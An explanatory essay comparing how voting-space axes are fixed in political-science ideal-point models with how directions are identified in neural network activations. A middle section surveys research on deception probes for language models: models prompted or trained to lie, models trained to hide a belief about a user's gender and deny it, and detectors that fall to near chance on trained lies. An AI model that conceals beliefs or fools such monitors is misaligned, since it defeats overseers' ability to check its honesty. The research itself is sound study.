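All three methods put Corbyn and Skinner closer to Hague than they put the loyalists. Party leaders tell their MPs how to vote in about 99% of votes, and the opposition tries to defeat the government whatever the bill. The main line therefore runs from government to opposition, much as it did in the Brazilian votes, and a government MP who sometimes votes with the opposition lands in between. "Support for the government" would be a fair label for this line.

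Agreement between the methods doesn't resolve the problem, because they all use the same votes. The problem appears even without an ideal-point model. Spirling and Quinn measured the distance between pairs of voting records and found Hague closer to Corbyn (33.74) than to Radice (34.54). They concluded that no simple rotation or stretching of the space would fix this, and sorted Labour MPs into blocs with similar records instead of placing them on a line.

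### Why NOMINATE places Ocasio-Cortez among the moderates

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, entered the US House in January 2019. She supported the Green New Deal and the abolition of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, yet NOMINATE ranked her 41st most liberal of 56 new Democrats. In an analysis for Voteview, the political scientist Jeffrey Lewis traced this ranking to a few votes.

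On roll call 48, a bill to fund the government, she was the only Democrat to vote nay, and only ten Republicans voted yea. She also voted nay on two stopgap funding measures, roll calls 45 and 50. Even with her estimated position as moderate as it was, NOMINATE gave each of these three nays a probability of 2% or less. It gave about 16% to her nay on roll call 6, which adopted part of the House's rules. Lewis notes that people who follow Congress recognise a vote against the rules as a protest. NOMINATE uses only the vote, which matches the Republicans', so it moves her estimated position towards theirs.

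Defecting alone affects a member's estimated position more than defecting in a group. When many liberals vote with the Republicans, NOMINATE estimates that the roll call hardly separates left from right, so it gives the vote little weight. When one Democrat defects, the roll call still separates the parties sharply, so the defection is strong evidence about that member's position. This is also how NOMINATE identifies Susan Collins, a Republican senator who often breaks with her party, as a moderate.

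Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, who with Ocasio-Cortez formed the original "Squad" of outspoken progressives, at first ranked among the most liberal Democrats. Their estimated positions then moved towards hers after votes on border funding, as Lewis reports in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*. The most influential vote was roll call 413, on which the four were the only Democrats to vote nay, alongside all but three Republicans.

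A calculation from Lewis's figures shows how much one vote can affect a member's estimated position. Lauren Underwood, another new Democrat, voted yea on roll call 413. At her estimated position, the probability of a yea rounds to 100.0%, so the probability of a nay is at most 0.05%. The probability of a nay averages 18.9% at the four members' own positions, which is at least 378 times as high. It would take about 600 other votes to offset that one nay, if each were 1% more probable at Underwood's position than at theirs. Most votes fit about equally well at either position.

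Lewis expected the four members' scores to move back to the left as the House took more votes that divided progressives from moderates. But *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) reports that Ocasio-Cortez still scored to the right of about 90% of House Democrats even after that Congress ended.

### Letting both ends vote nay

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's repair is an unfolding model, in which support for a proposal peaks at some point on the line and falls away on both sides. Behind the two votes that anyone can observe, the model assumes four possible responses. A member may reject the bill from the left, accept it from the left, accept it from the right or reject it from the right. The model gives each response a probability, then adds the two acceptances to get the probability of a yea. For a yes-or-no vote, their formula simplifies to

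P(yea) = c·cosh(ad/2) / [cosh(3ad/2) + c·cosh(ad/2)].

Here d is the member's position minus the position of the peak, a is the roll call's discrimination, and c sets how high and wide the peak is. The function cosh(z) is (e^z + e^−z)/2, which is the same for z and −z, so members equally far from the peak on either side are equally likely to vote yea. With a = 1 and c = e (about 2.72), the probability of a yea vote is 0.73 at the peak, 0.57 one unit away, 0.29 two units away and 0.12 three units away.

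If the peak lies beyond the most extreme member, every member is on the same side of it. The curve then only rises or only falls across the members, so the unfolding model behaves like the standard one. *Ends Against the Middle* reports that the positions from the two models correlated at 0.999 on simulated votes that obeyed the standard model.

In nearly 17% of the roll calls in the House of 2019–2021, the probability of a yes vote rose and then fell from the liberal end to the conservative end, which the standard model doesn't allow. On one bill to prevent a government shutdown, Republicans objected that it had no money for a border wall, while liberal Democrats objected that it didn't cut funding for border detention enough. The unfolding model, which allows for this pattern, fitted the voting record better than the standard model and ranked the four Squad members as the most liberal in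 the House.

The model still has no direct evidence of anyone's reasons and infers from a member's other votes which side a nay probably came from. This inference is easier to check for the US Supreme Court, because justices explain their votes in writing. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a 2015 tax case, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine at issue didn't exist. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought the majority had applied it too strictly. A standard model treats the votes in this case as almost uninformative. The unfolding model puts the two pairs of dissenters on opposite sides of the majority, which matches their written opinions.

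Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested whether the unfolding model had only found a second dimension. When they simulated votes with two ordinary dimensions, the model recovered the first. They concede that a dimension such as party loyalty could still produce misleading results if it weakened towards the extremes.

### Adding protest as a second cause

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, took a different approach to House votes between 1889 and 2022. They kept the standard model for most votes but gave some nays a second possible cause. When at least 90% of the majority party votes yea, each of its members has a personal probability ρ of voting nay in protest, and otherwise votes by position. If p is the probability of a yea on position alone, then

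P(nay) = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − p),

and the probability that an observed nay was a protest is ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)].

Suppose ρ is 0.05. A nay from a very liberal Democrat whose position implies a yea with p = 0.99 has an 84% chance of being a protest, compared with 8% for a moderate with p = 0.4. The estimation procedure gives probable protests less weight when estimating a member's position, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats. It can therefore treat Ocasio-Cortez differently from Jared Golden, the only Democrat to vote against a bill to expand background checks on gun purchases. Golden's other votes were also conservative for a Democrat, so his nay still counts as evidence of his position.

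Protests are rare. They were possible on 27.4% of bills, and those bills drew an average of three each. With about 250 members in the majority, that is just over 1% of the votes where a protest was possible, and fewer than 1 in 500 of all votes. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* puts the share at roughly 1% to 3% of votes, which fits only the votes where a protest was possible.

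The adjustment hardly moves most members. In most Congresses, the majority party's old and new scores correlate at close to 1. But a few members move a long way. In the Congress of 2021–2022, the standard model ranked the Squad, by then six members, between 56th and 187th most liberal, while the protest model ranked them among the seven most liberal. Edward Vreeland, a Republican who served in 1903 and 1904, went from 95th most conservative to 2nd.

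The Squad's reputation is weak evidence for this model, since the odd scores of its members prompted Fowler and Lewis to build it. Campaign donations provide a more independent check. Among majority-party members, the adjusted scores agreed with donation-based scores better than the standard scores did in 20 of 21 Congresses. That supports the new positions more than it supports the word "protest", which is itself a label for nays that a member's other votes don't predict. Fowler and Lewis suggest that Vreeland may have been objecting to the new powers of Speaker Joseph Cannon, but Vreeland later became Cannon's ally, so something other than protest may explain his votes.

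### What a "deception" probe learns from

Language models also produce false statements for several reasons. A model may have wrong information, play a character, follow an instruction or repeat a response it learned in training. It may also deceive strategically, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. In the paper, a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour.

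Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a well-known deception probe in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and rebuild it in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data pair factual statements with system prompts (background instructions a model receives before a conversation) that tell the model to be honest or deceptive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement and train a linear probe on the activations at the five tokens (word fragments) before the cut. To score a new answer, they average the probe's output over the whole answer. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chatbot replies.

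Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. It is still uncertain whether the label is right, because "deceptive" in the training pairs means that the prompt asked for deception. The probe could therefore learn to detect the instruction, the role that the instruction sets up, or an intention to mislead.

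Smith and colleagues found similar ambiguities in the data for testing such probes. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, surrounded by stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, although it reads like fiction. When the researchers followed MASK prompts with an instruction to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped the character.

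In an early version of a test called Harm Pressure, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, announces a plan to build a bioweapon and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model can otherwise answer the question correctly. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was refusing to help while still obeying the demand for one letter. They caution that other models may interpret the prompt differently.

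A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was an error, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

### Lies with evidence of belief

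Newer benchmarks try to establish what a model believes before counting its answer as a lie. Liars' Bench, introduced by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, covers models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues cite its finding that existing detectors often performed near chance, but they suspect that many of the trained models in such tests had learned a reflex and didn't believe the opposite of what they claimed.

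Cooney and colleagues built their own benchmark of prompted lies, Varied Deception, which has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which largely rules out ignorance as the cause of a false answer. They also trained 13 models to hide something. One type of model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

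The researchers had also trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models could have been merely imitating it. The researchers therefore looked for the belief in tasks that included no question about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6.

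The data sets rule out different causes:

| Data | What counts as deceptive | Other causes it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's training pairs | text that follows an instruction to deceive | obedience, role-play |
| MASK | contradicting a fact in the prompt | writing fiction |
| Harm Pressure, early version | a wrong answer to a question the model can answer | obeying the demand for one letter |
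| Varied Deception | an answer under a prompt to lie | obedience, role-play, a changed belief |
| Cooney's trained models | denying a belief that appears in the reasoning | imitation of the training examples |

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Chance is 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. A method in which the model is asked 50 unrelated yes–no questions after each answer fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Cooney and colleagues' new probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Its training data include lies followed by "yes" and lies followed by "no", so the word "no" alone doesn't reveal the label.

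Part of the drop for Goldowsky-Dill's probe comes from its threshold. The probe's AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. It is still unknown whether this holds for trained lies.

In another experiment, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of models without the special training. They then asked questions that called for a lie, such as whether the model knew the user's gender, and control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knew the user's age. The same instructions come before both kinds of question, so a probe that detects only an instruction to deceive can't tell the answers apart. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored close to chance, as an instruction detector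 would, though the change of subject from general facts to the user could also explain this. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which is better evidence that it responds to the lie itself. Its lower score on trained models therefore probably comes from the training.

### Testing the reason

A label such as "deception" describes why a model made a statement, so validating it takes more than separating false statements from true ones. A researcher needs false answers with the same content but different causes. A model might give the same wrong date by mistake, while playing an openly fictional role, because the user asked for a wrong answer, or to mislead. A deception probe should score the attempt to mislead above the other three. If only the mistake gets a low score, the probe may be detecting statements the model knows are false, which Smith and colleagues consider a useful target in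 its own right. Truth probes need a similar test of whether they track the facts or the model's beliefs about them.

We need evidence beyond the answer itself to find its cause. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent is likely to believe, and stops when the bluff can't work, whereas a conditioned response continues regardless. Actions can also provide evidence of the cause, as the French translations did.

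Some uses of a detector require less than others. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector helps auditors notice misbehaviour of some kind, from a "strong hope", that it supports confident claims about what a model believes. A probe for deceptive instructions might fulfil the weak hope, just as Ocasio-Cortez's moderate score still predicts most of her votes, but the probe could not support a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

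The evidence of belief also creates a problem for the strong hope, because a researcher can test a detector only on lies that another method has already identified. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in it. Smith and colleagues warn that when labels come from written reasoning, all unspoken deception is labelled honest, so a probe that only detected talk of deceiving someone would pass the test.

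## What fixes the axes of a voting space?

Legislators may divide one way over economics, for example, and another way over region. A model then needs two dimensions and a name for each. The votes show where legislators stand relative to one another, but not which way the axes should point. Many choices of axes fit the same votes equally well, a problem statisticians call rotation indeterminacy.

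### Turning the axes

In two dimensions, a legislator's ideal point x and a roll call's discrimination vector β each have two entries. The probability of a yea is still Φ(β·x − α), where β·x is now β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. A legislator's position affects the vote only through this dot product.

Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns every vector through the same angle. Replace every x by Rx and every β by Rβ. Then

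(Rβ)·(Rx) = βᵀRᵀRx = β·x,

because the transpose of a rotation undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Every predicted probability stays the same, and no voting record, however long, can favour one set of axes over the other.

A 45-degree anticlockwise turn, for example, moves the point (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). A roll call with β = (1, 1) loads equally on both dimensions, meaning it separates legislators along both. After the turn its vector is (0, 1.41), so it loads only on the second dimension. A legislator at (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71). The dot product of the roll call's vector and the legislator's position is 1 before the turn and still 1 after it (1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1). A roll call with β = (1, 0) loads only on the first dimension before the turn, but its vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), which loads on both.

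The same turn can change what an axis from real voting data seems to measure. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, by Poole, Lewis and colleagues, lists two-dimensional scores for some members of the Senate of 1967–68. The last two columns below show the scores of five of these senators after a 45-degree turn.

| Senator | First dimension | Second dimension | First, turned | Second, turned |
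|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruening, Democrat, Alaska | −0.72 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| Kuchel, Republican, California | −0.08 | −0.57 | 0.35 | −0.46 |
| Hill, Democrat, Alabama | 0.42 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| McClellan, Democrat, Arkansas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Fannin, Republican, Arizona | 0.83 | −0.24 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

On the original first dimension, Kuchel is to the left of two southern Democrats, so "liberal–conservative" seems a better name than "party". After the rotation, both Republicans are to the right of all three Democrats, and "party" fits well. The rotation also separates the parties among all nine senators whose scores the manual prints. (W-NOMINATE weights its two dimensions differently, which changes the angle needed to get this order but doesn't prevent it.) Because the votes fit both sets of axes equally well, Poole and Rosenthal could read their two dimensions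 as economic and regional or, after rotating them, as ideology and party loyalty.

### How many restrictions a model needs

Clinton and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix A, not just a rotation R, preserves the dot product β·x as long as the discrimination vectors change to compensate. If x becomes Ax and β becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹β, the new dot product is βᵀA⁻¹Ax, which equals β·x. Such a matrix can stretch one dimension and leave the other unchanged, or tilt the axes so that they no longer meet at a right angle. A researcher can also shift every ideal point by the same vector c and compensate by adding the new β·c to each α.

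In D dimensions, A has D² entries and c has D, so D(D + 1) numbers are free. Douglas Rivers proved in 2003 that a model needs this many independent restrictions on the ideal points, which means two on a line, six in a plane and twelve in three dimensions.

In one dimension, the two restrictions set the zero point and the unit. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing Edward Kennedy, a liberal senator, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative one, at +1. Another option is to give the ideal points a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the whole line can still flip. In *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (2009), Clinton and Jackman report that the flip rarely matters for recent Congresses, because their estimation procedure never switches from one orientation to its mirror image. They call the problem "more delicate" in higher dimensions.

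Changing the zero point, unit or direction of a one-dimensional scale either preserves the legislators' order or reverses it. In two dimensions, rotating the axes can change which side of Hill Kuchel falls on along a given axis without reversing the whole order, so a name that fits the axis before rotation may not fit it afterwards.

### A second dimension for the Senate of 1997–98

Jackman ran into this difficulty when he looked for a second dimension in a strongly partisan Senate. He analysed the 486 roll calls from January 1997 to October 1998 that had at least three senators on the losing side. With one dimension, 446 of them discriminated between senators, meaning that the middle 90% of the estimated distribution for β lay entirely on one side of zero. The roll calls that discriminated most were decided 55 to 45, the same as the split of seats between the parties.

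Most of the other 40 were lopsided votes, on which nearly everyone agreed. But five of them were held on April 30, 1998, and four of those were about expanding NATO to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Jackman guessed that these votes reflected a second dimension.

Jackman's first attempts at a two-dimensional model, made without this guess, gave no usable positions because the estimates mixed different orientations of the axes. He then used two of the NATO votes as anchors. Roll call 111 would have delayed ratification until the three countries joined the European Union, and roll call 117 was final passage, by 80 to 19. In a Bayesian model like his, each parameter has a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher assumes before seeing the votes. For both anchors, Jackman centred the prior for the first-dimension discrimination parameter on 0, with a standard deviation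 of only 0.1. He centred the second-dimension prior on −4 for roll call 111 and 4 for roll call 117, with a standard deviation of 2. The other 968 of the model's 972 discrimination parameters got vague priors.

The second dimension barely improved the predictions. The share of votes classified correctly rose from 87.78% to 88.62%, about 400 more out of 47,739, and the model had 586 more parameters. (For the Senate of 1967–68, W-NOMINATE's second dimension raised the share from 80.45% to 84.28%.) Two standard measures penalise a model for its parameters. The two-dimensional model did better on one, the Akaike criterion, but worse on the other, the Schwarz criterion, which has a heavier penalty. The senators were also so close together on the second dimension, and their positions so uncertain, that Jackman could hardly put them in order.

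The second dimension is easier to interpret from the roll calls than from the senators. Jackman found 38 "pure" second-dimension votes, which discriminated on the second dimension but not on the first, and 26 of these were among the 40 that the one-dimensional model couldn't explain. Many concerned trade, including votes on "fast-track" trade agreements, on sanctions, and on a programme to promote American goods abroad. Others concerned ethanol, tobacco, disaster spending and senators' own pay. Jackman described the dimension as "free-trade/internationalist" but added that the name doesn't cover all of its content. The discrimination values support this, since the vote on senators' pay had a second-dimension value of 9.7, whereas a NATO vote that he hadn't used as an anchor had one of 6.5, ignoring the sign.

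The figure of 38 depends on where the anchors put the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make the same 38 votes load on both dimensions, and some of the 151 votes that loaded on both would load on only one. But these 38 votes separated senators along nearly the same direction as the NATO votes did, which is surprising for votes on ethanol and pay. This would be true wherever the axes were placed, even if nobody had named the dimension.

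### Eight solutions or a full circle

Jackman wrote that a two-dimensional model without anchors has eight equivalent solutions. Each dimension can be reversed, and the two can be swapped, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

With priors like his, infinitely many orientations of the axes are equally probable. Each ideal point has a standard normal prior in both dimensions, so its prior density is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2). This depends only on the point's distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. The vague priors on the discrimination vectors are also the same in every direction. Rotating the points and vectors together by any angle therefore changes neither the fit to the votes nor the prior density.

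The estimated distribution of any one legislator's position forms a ring around the origin. More votes make the ring thinner but never break it into eight separate peaks. Only when something else has fixed the two lines along which the axes run are there just eight solutions, which differ by flips and swaps of the axes.

Ignoring this freedom can ruin an estimate. A program that sampled points all around the ring and then averaged them would put every legislator at the ring's centre, the origin. Bakker and Poole (2011) warn in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling* that mirror images alone can pull all the estimates towards zero.

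The NATO anchors solve the larger problem as well as the one Jackman described. A 45-degree rotation would change a discrimination vector of (0, 4) into (−2.83, 2.83), putting its first coordinate 28 prior standard deviations from zero. The anchors don't determine which party is on the left of the first dimension. In one-dimensional models, Jackman handles this by starting the estimation with the Democrats on the left, and they stay there.

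Shin, Lim and Park (2025), in *ℓ1-based Bayesian Ideal Point Model for Multidimensional Politics*, remove the "infinite rotational turns" by using ℓ1 distance, which adds up the gaps between two points along each axis. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, but after a 45-degree rotation they are about 1.41 apart, or 0.71 along each axis, so the predicted votes change too. Only flips and swaps of the axes keep every ℓ1 distance the same, which leaves eight equivalent versions of a two-dimensional map. In simulations, the method recovered positions that Shin and colleagues had chosen in advance. They then applied it to the House of 1891–1899, when sectional divisions cut across the parties.

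The votes can fix the axes in this model because the model assumes that legislators judge a bill by adding up their separate disagreements with it along each axis, perhaps one for the currency and one for the South. If legislators instead respond to straight-line distance, the method will still pick out axes, but they needn't correspond to anything in the legislators' reasoning.

### Rules for choosing the axes

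The simplest rule is to anchor the space by fixing the positions of chosen legislators. *Legislators*, an online tutorial, fixes the two Senate party leaders of 2005–07, the Republican Bill Frist at 1 and the Democrat Harry Reid at −1, because the main dimension is expected to be liberal–conservative. In one dimension this is harmless because it sets only the line's units and direction. But it doesn't support the label "liberal–conservative", because anyone who wanted to call the line "party" would choose the same two anchors.

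In a plane, fixing the positions of three legislators provides all six restrictions, provided that the three don't lie on one line. But poorly chosen positions can distort the space. Suppose that three legislators belong at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), and the researcher puts the third at (0, 1) instead. The second dimension is then five times too long, so a minor disagreement looks as important as a major one. The model's fit doesn't reveal the error, because the predicted votes are the same. Bakker and Poole add that fixing some legislators' coordinates transfers the uncertainty about them to the other legislators' coordinates.

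W-NOMINATE requires much less. For each dimension, the user names one legislator who must have a positive score, which fixes only the dimension's sign.

To anchor votes, as Jackman did, a researcher has to know what they were about. Fixing one vote's weight on the first dimension at zero is enough to stop the axes from rotating. Doing the same for a second vote also assumes that the two votes divide senators along the same direction. Jackman had good evidence for this assumption. Only four senators voted nay on both NATO roll calls and only two voted yea on both, and a model with just one of the anchors gave almost the same results.

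The anchor may reflect more than the issue it is meant to represent. If the direction of a supposed trade vote is 20 degrees away from trade and towards party, the second axis turns by 20 degrees. A senator with a party score of 1 and no distinctive views on trade would then score 0.34 on "trade". Shin (2024), in *Measuring Issue Specific Ideal Points from Roll Call Votes*, relies less on any single vote by letting users label many votes by issue and estimating an axis for each issue from those labels. Zucco and Lauderdale used information from outside the voting record, fixing the left–right axis with the party placements from their survey of Brazilian legislators.

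Jackman thinks anchors can be more than a technical device, because they let researchers "prelabel" a dimension they care about. He compares this to how interest groups build their ratings, by choosing the votes first. A prelabelled axis has a clear meaning at the start, but the other votes that line up with it may still be about something else, as the vote on senators' pay was.

Principal components analysis orders axes by variance, so the first axis runs in the direction along which legislators differ most. This method needs no political knowledge, and it fixes the axes, except for which end is positive, unless two directions have equal variance. But Freyaldenhoven (2023) points out in *Identification through Sparsity in Factor Models* that the resulting axes are still only a rotation of the true factors. Calling the first axis a real influence on voting assumes that the influences are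 uncorrelated and differ in size.

Party competition easily violates this assumption. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulated legislatures, the gap between the parties added variance along the line joining their average positions. If the parties were equally far apart on two issues, the first axis would therefore lie at 45 degrees to both and measure their sum.

The fourth rule, sparsity, selects axes so that most votes load heavily on one dimension and barely on the others. *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models* (2020), an earlier version of Freyaldenhoven's work, does this by minimizing the sum of the absolute values of all the loadings. For the vote with β = (1, 1), that sum is 2 on the original axes and 1.41 after the 45-degree turn, so the rule selects the turned axes. For a vote with β = (1, 0), the sum is 1 on the original axes and 1.41 after the turn, so the rule selects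 the original ones.

The sparsest axes for a whole record depend on the mix of votes in it. Suppose 50 votes load only on the first dimension and 50 only on the second, all with loadings of 1. If we add 60 votes with β = (1, 1), the total is 220 on the original axes and 226 on the turned ones, so the original axes are sparser. With 80 such votes, the totals are 260 and 255, so the turned axes are sparser. Twenty more roll calls of one kind have turned the axes by 45 degrees, even though no legislator has changed position. Sparse axes can therefore depend on which votes the leadership brings to the floor. In Jackman's two-dimensional model, 31% of the roll calls loaded on both dimensions, so it isn't obvious that each vote in Congress is about a single issue.

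Varimax, an older rotation rule, rests on a similar idea. Rohe and Zeng's *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) proves that it can recover the true axes if the factors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as sparse factors do. If the scores are instead independent and normal with equal spread, they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data can't identify the axes. The closer the tails are to normal, the more data recovery takes. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size with a term that grows as 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness that equals 3 for a normal distribution. Rohe and Zeng note that researchers can check the heavy-tail condition in their data, which makes sparsity easier to test than the other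 rules. Sparse autoencoders rely on a version of the same assumption.

### What stays the same

Some results don't depend on any of these rules.

| Quantity | After a rotation | After any invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes | same | same |
| Order of legislators along one roll call's direction | same | same |
| Distance between two legislators | same | different |
| Angle between two roll calls' directions | same | different |
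| Score on the first dimension | different | different |
| Number of votes that load on one dimension only | different | different |

In the table of senators, Hill and Kuchel are 1.50 apart both before and after the rotation, although their order on the first dimension reverses. Rotation therefore doesn't affect claims about which senators are close together or whether a party has split into factions, but it does affect claims about "the first dimension".

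Distances still depend on the relative scale of the two dimensions, which the votes alone can't determine in this model. Jackman treats the much wider spread of senators on his first dimension as a sign of its importance. That reading relies on his use of the same priors for both dimensions.

In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also object that the utilities in conventional models don't behave like distances. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. In the paper's alternative model, the log-odds of a yea fall in proportion to the ordinary distance between a legislator and a bill. Stretching one dimension then changes the predicted votes, so the votes carry information about the dimensions'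 relative scale, but rotating the axes still leaves the predictions unchanged.

Lee, Kim and Jin (2026), in *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, use this model to avoid naming the axes. They studied the South Korean National Assembly of 2004–2008, where one-dimensional methods give conflicting results. NOMINATE puts the social democrats of the Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the larger, liberal Uri Party near the centre. A Bayesian model instead puts Uri furthest left and moves the social democrats to the right.

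They simulated many possible maps of the legislators and bills and turned each to match the others as closely as possible. This step, called Procrustes matching, makes the maps comparable but doesn't give their shared axes a meaning. They then examined how the distance from each legislator to each bill varied with the topics in the bill's text. Bills on taxation divided the parties sharply, while bills on the armed services and veterans hardly did. These results were similar in models with two to six dimensions but different in the one-dimensional model.

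## What fixes the axes of a neural network's activation space?

Political scientists estimate ideal points and discrimination parameters from the same votes, so they can rotate both together without changing any prediction. A researcher who fits a probe estimates only the weights w, because the network fixes the activations a. Rotating w alone changes the scores w·a and worsens the fit, so a probe's direction can't rotate freely as an ideal-point axis can.

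Observing the activations still leaves some choices open. If some coordinates are correlated, many directions predict a label about equally well. The angle between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, which training doesn't determine. Researchers who look for several directions at once also need a rule for placing axes within the subspace those directions span, as Jackman did for the Senate.

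### Different directions with the same scores

Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that on every training prompt both are 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A probe with weights (w₁, w₂) gives each true statement a score of w₁ + w₂, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. For example, (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both give the same score as each other on every training prompt, even though they point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. On a new prompt with activations (1, 0), the first gives 2 and the second gives −1.

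Real coordinates are rarely identical, but two different directions can give similar scores when the coordinates are strongly correlated. If a₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and a₂ is a₁ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores from (2, −1) and (−1, 2) correlate at 0.96, even though the cosine between the two directions is −0.8. Ying and colleagues used this kind of correlation between scores to predict how well truth probes transfer.

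Fitting routines choose by convention among weights that fit equally well. Ridge regression, which Kim and colleagues used for their ideology probes, penalises large weights, so with a small penalty it gives (0.5, 0.5) in this example. If we halve the units of a₂, so that its values double, the same penalty gives weights equivalent to (0.2, 0.8) in the old units. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that such a penalty ties the result to a particular geometry of the activation space.

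Only prompts on which a₁ and a₂ differ can separate these directions.

### What a cosine depends on

Researchers often use a cosine to argue that two directions represent different concepts, as Zhao and colleagues did with harmfulness and refusal. A cosine requires an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The general form is uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix for which uᵀMu is positive whenever u isn't zero. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity. The cosine is then

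uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv).

With the dot product, the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6. If we instead use uᵀMv, with an M that divides the product of the first coordinates by 4, the result is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the same two directions are at right angles.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training doesn't determine M. At its last step, a language model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of each word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, where A is any invertible matrix, and every product λ·γ stays the same. The algebra is the same as for an ideal-point model, with words in place of roll calls. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it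 can't favour one version over another, although the cosines differ between versions. (The argument covers the last step only, not the middle layers where most probes are.)

To choose an inner product, Park, Choe and Veitch add their own principle that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't make both changes. They call an inner product that follows this principle a causal inner product. To compute one, they assume that if two concepts can vary independently, a randomly drawn word's value on one is unrelated to its value on the other. This gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If the word vectors in the two-coordinate example had a variance of 4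 on the first coordinate, a variance of 1 on the second, and no covariance, this formula would give the M that produced the right angle.

Even this principle does not fully determine M. In d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, but requiring d concepts to be at right angles to each other gives only d(d − 1)/2 equations, which leaves d numbers undetermined. Park, Choe and Veitch set these to a convenient value and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing it.

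With this inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in three models and finds the languages largely separable.

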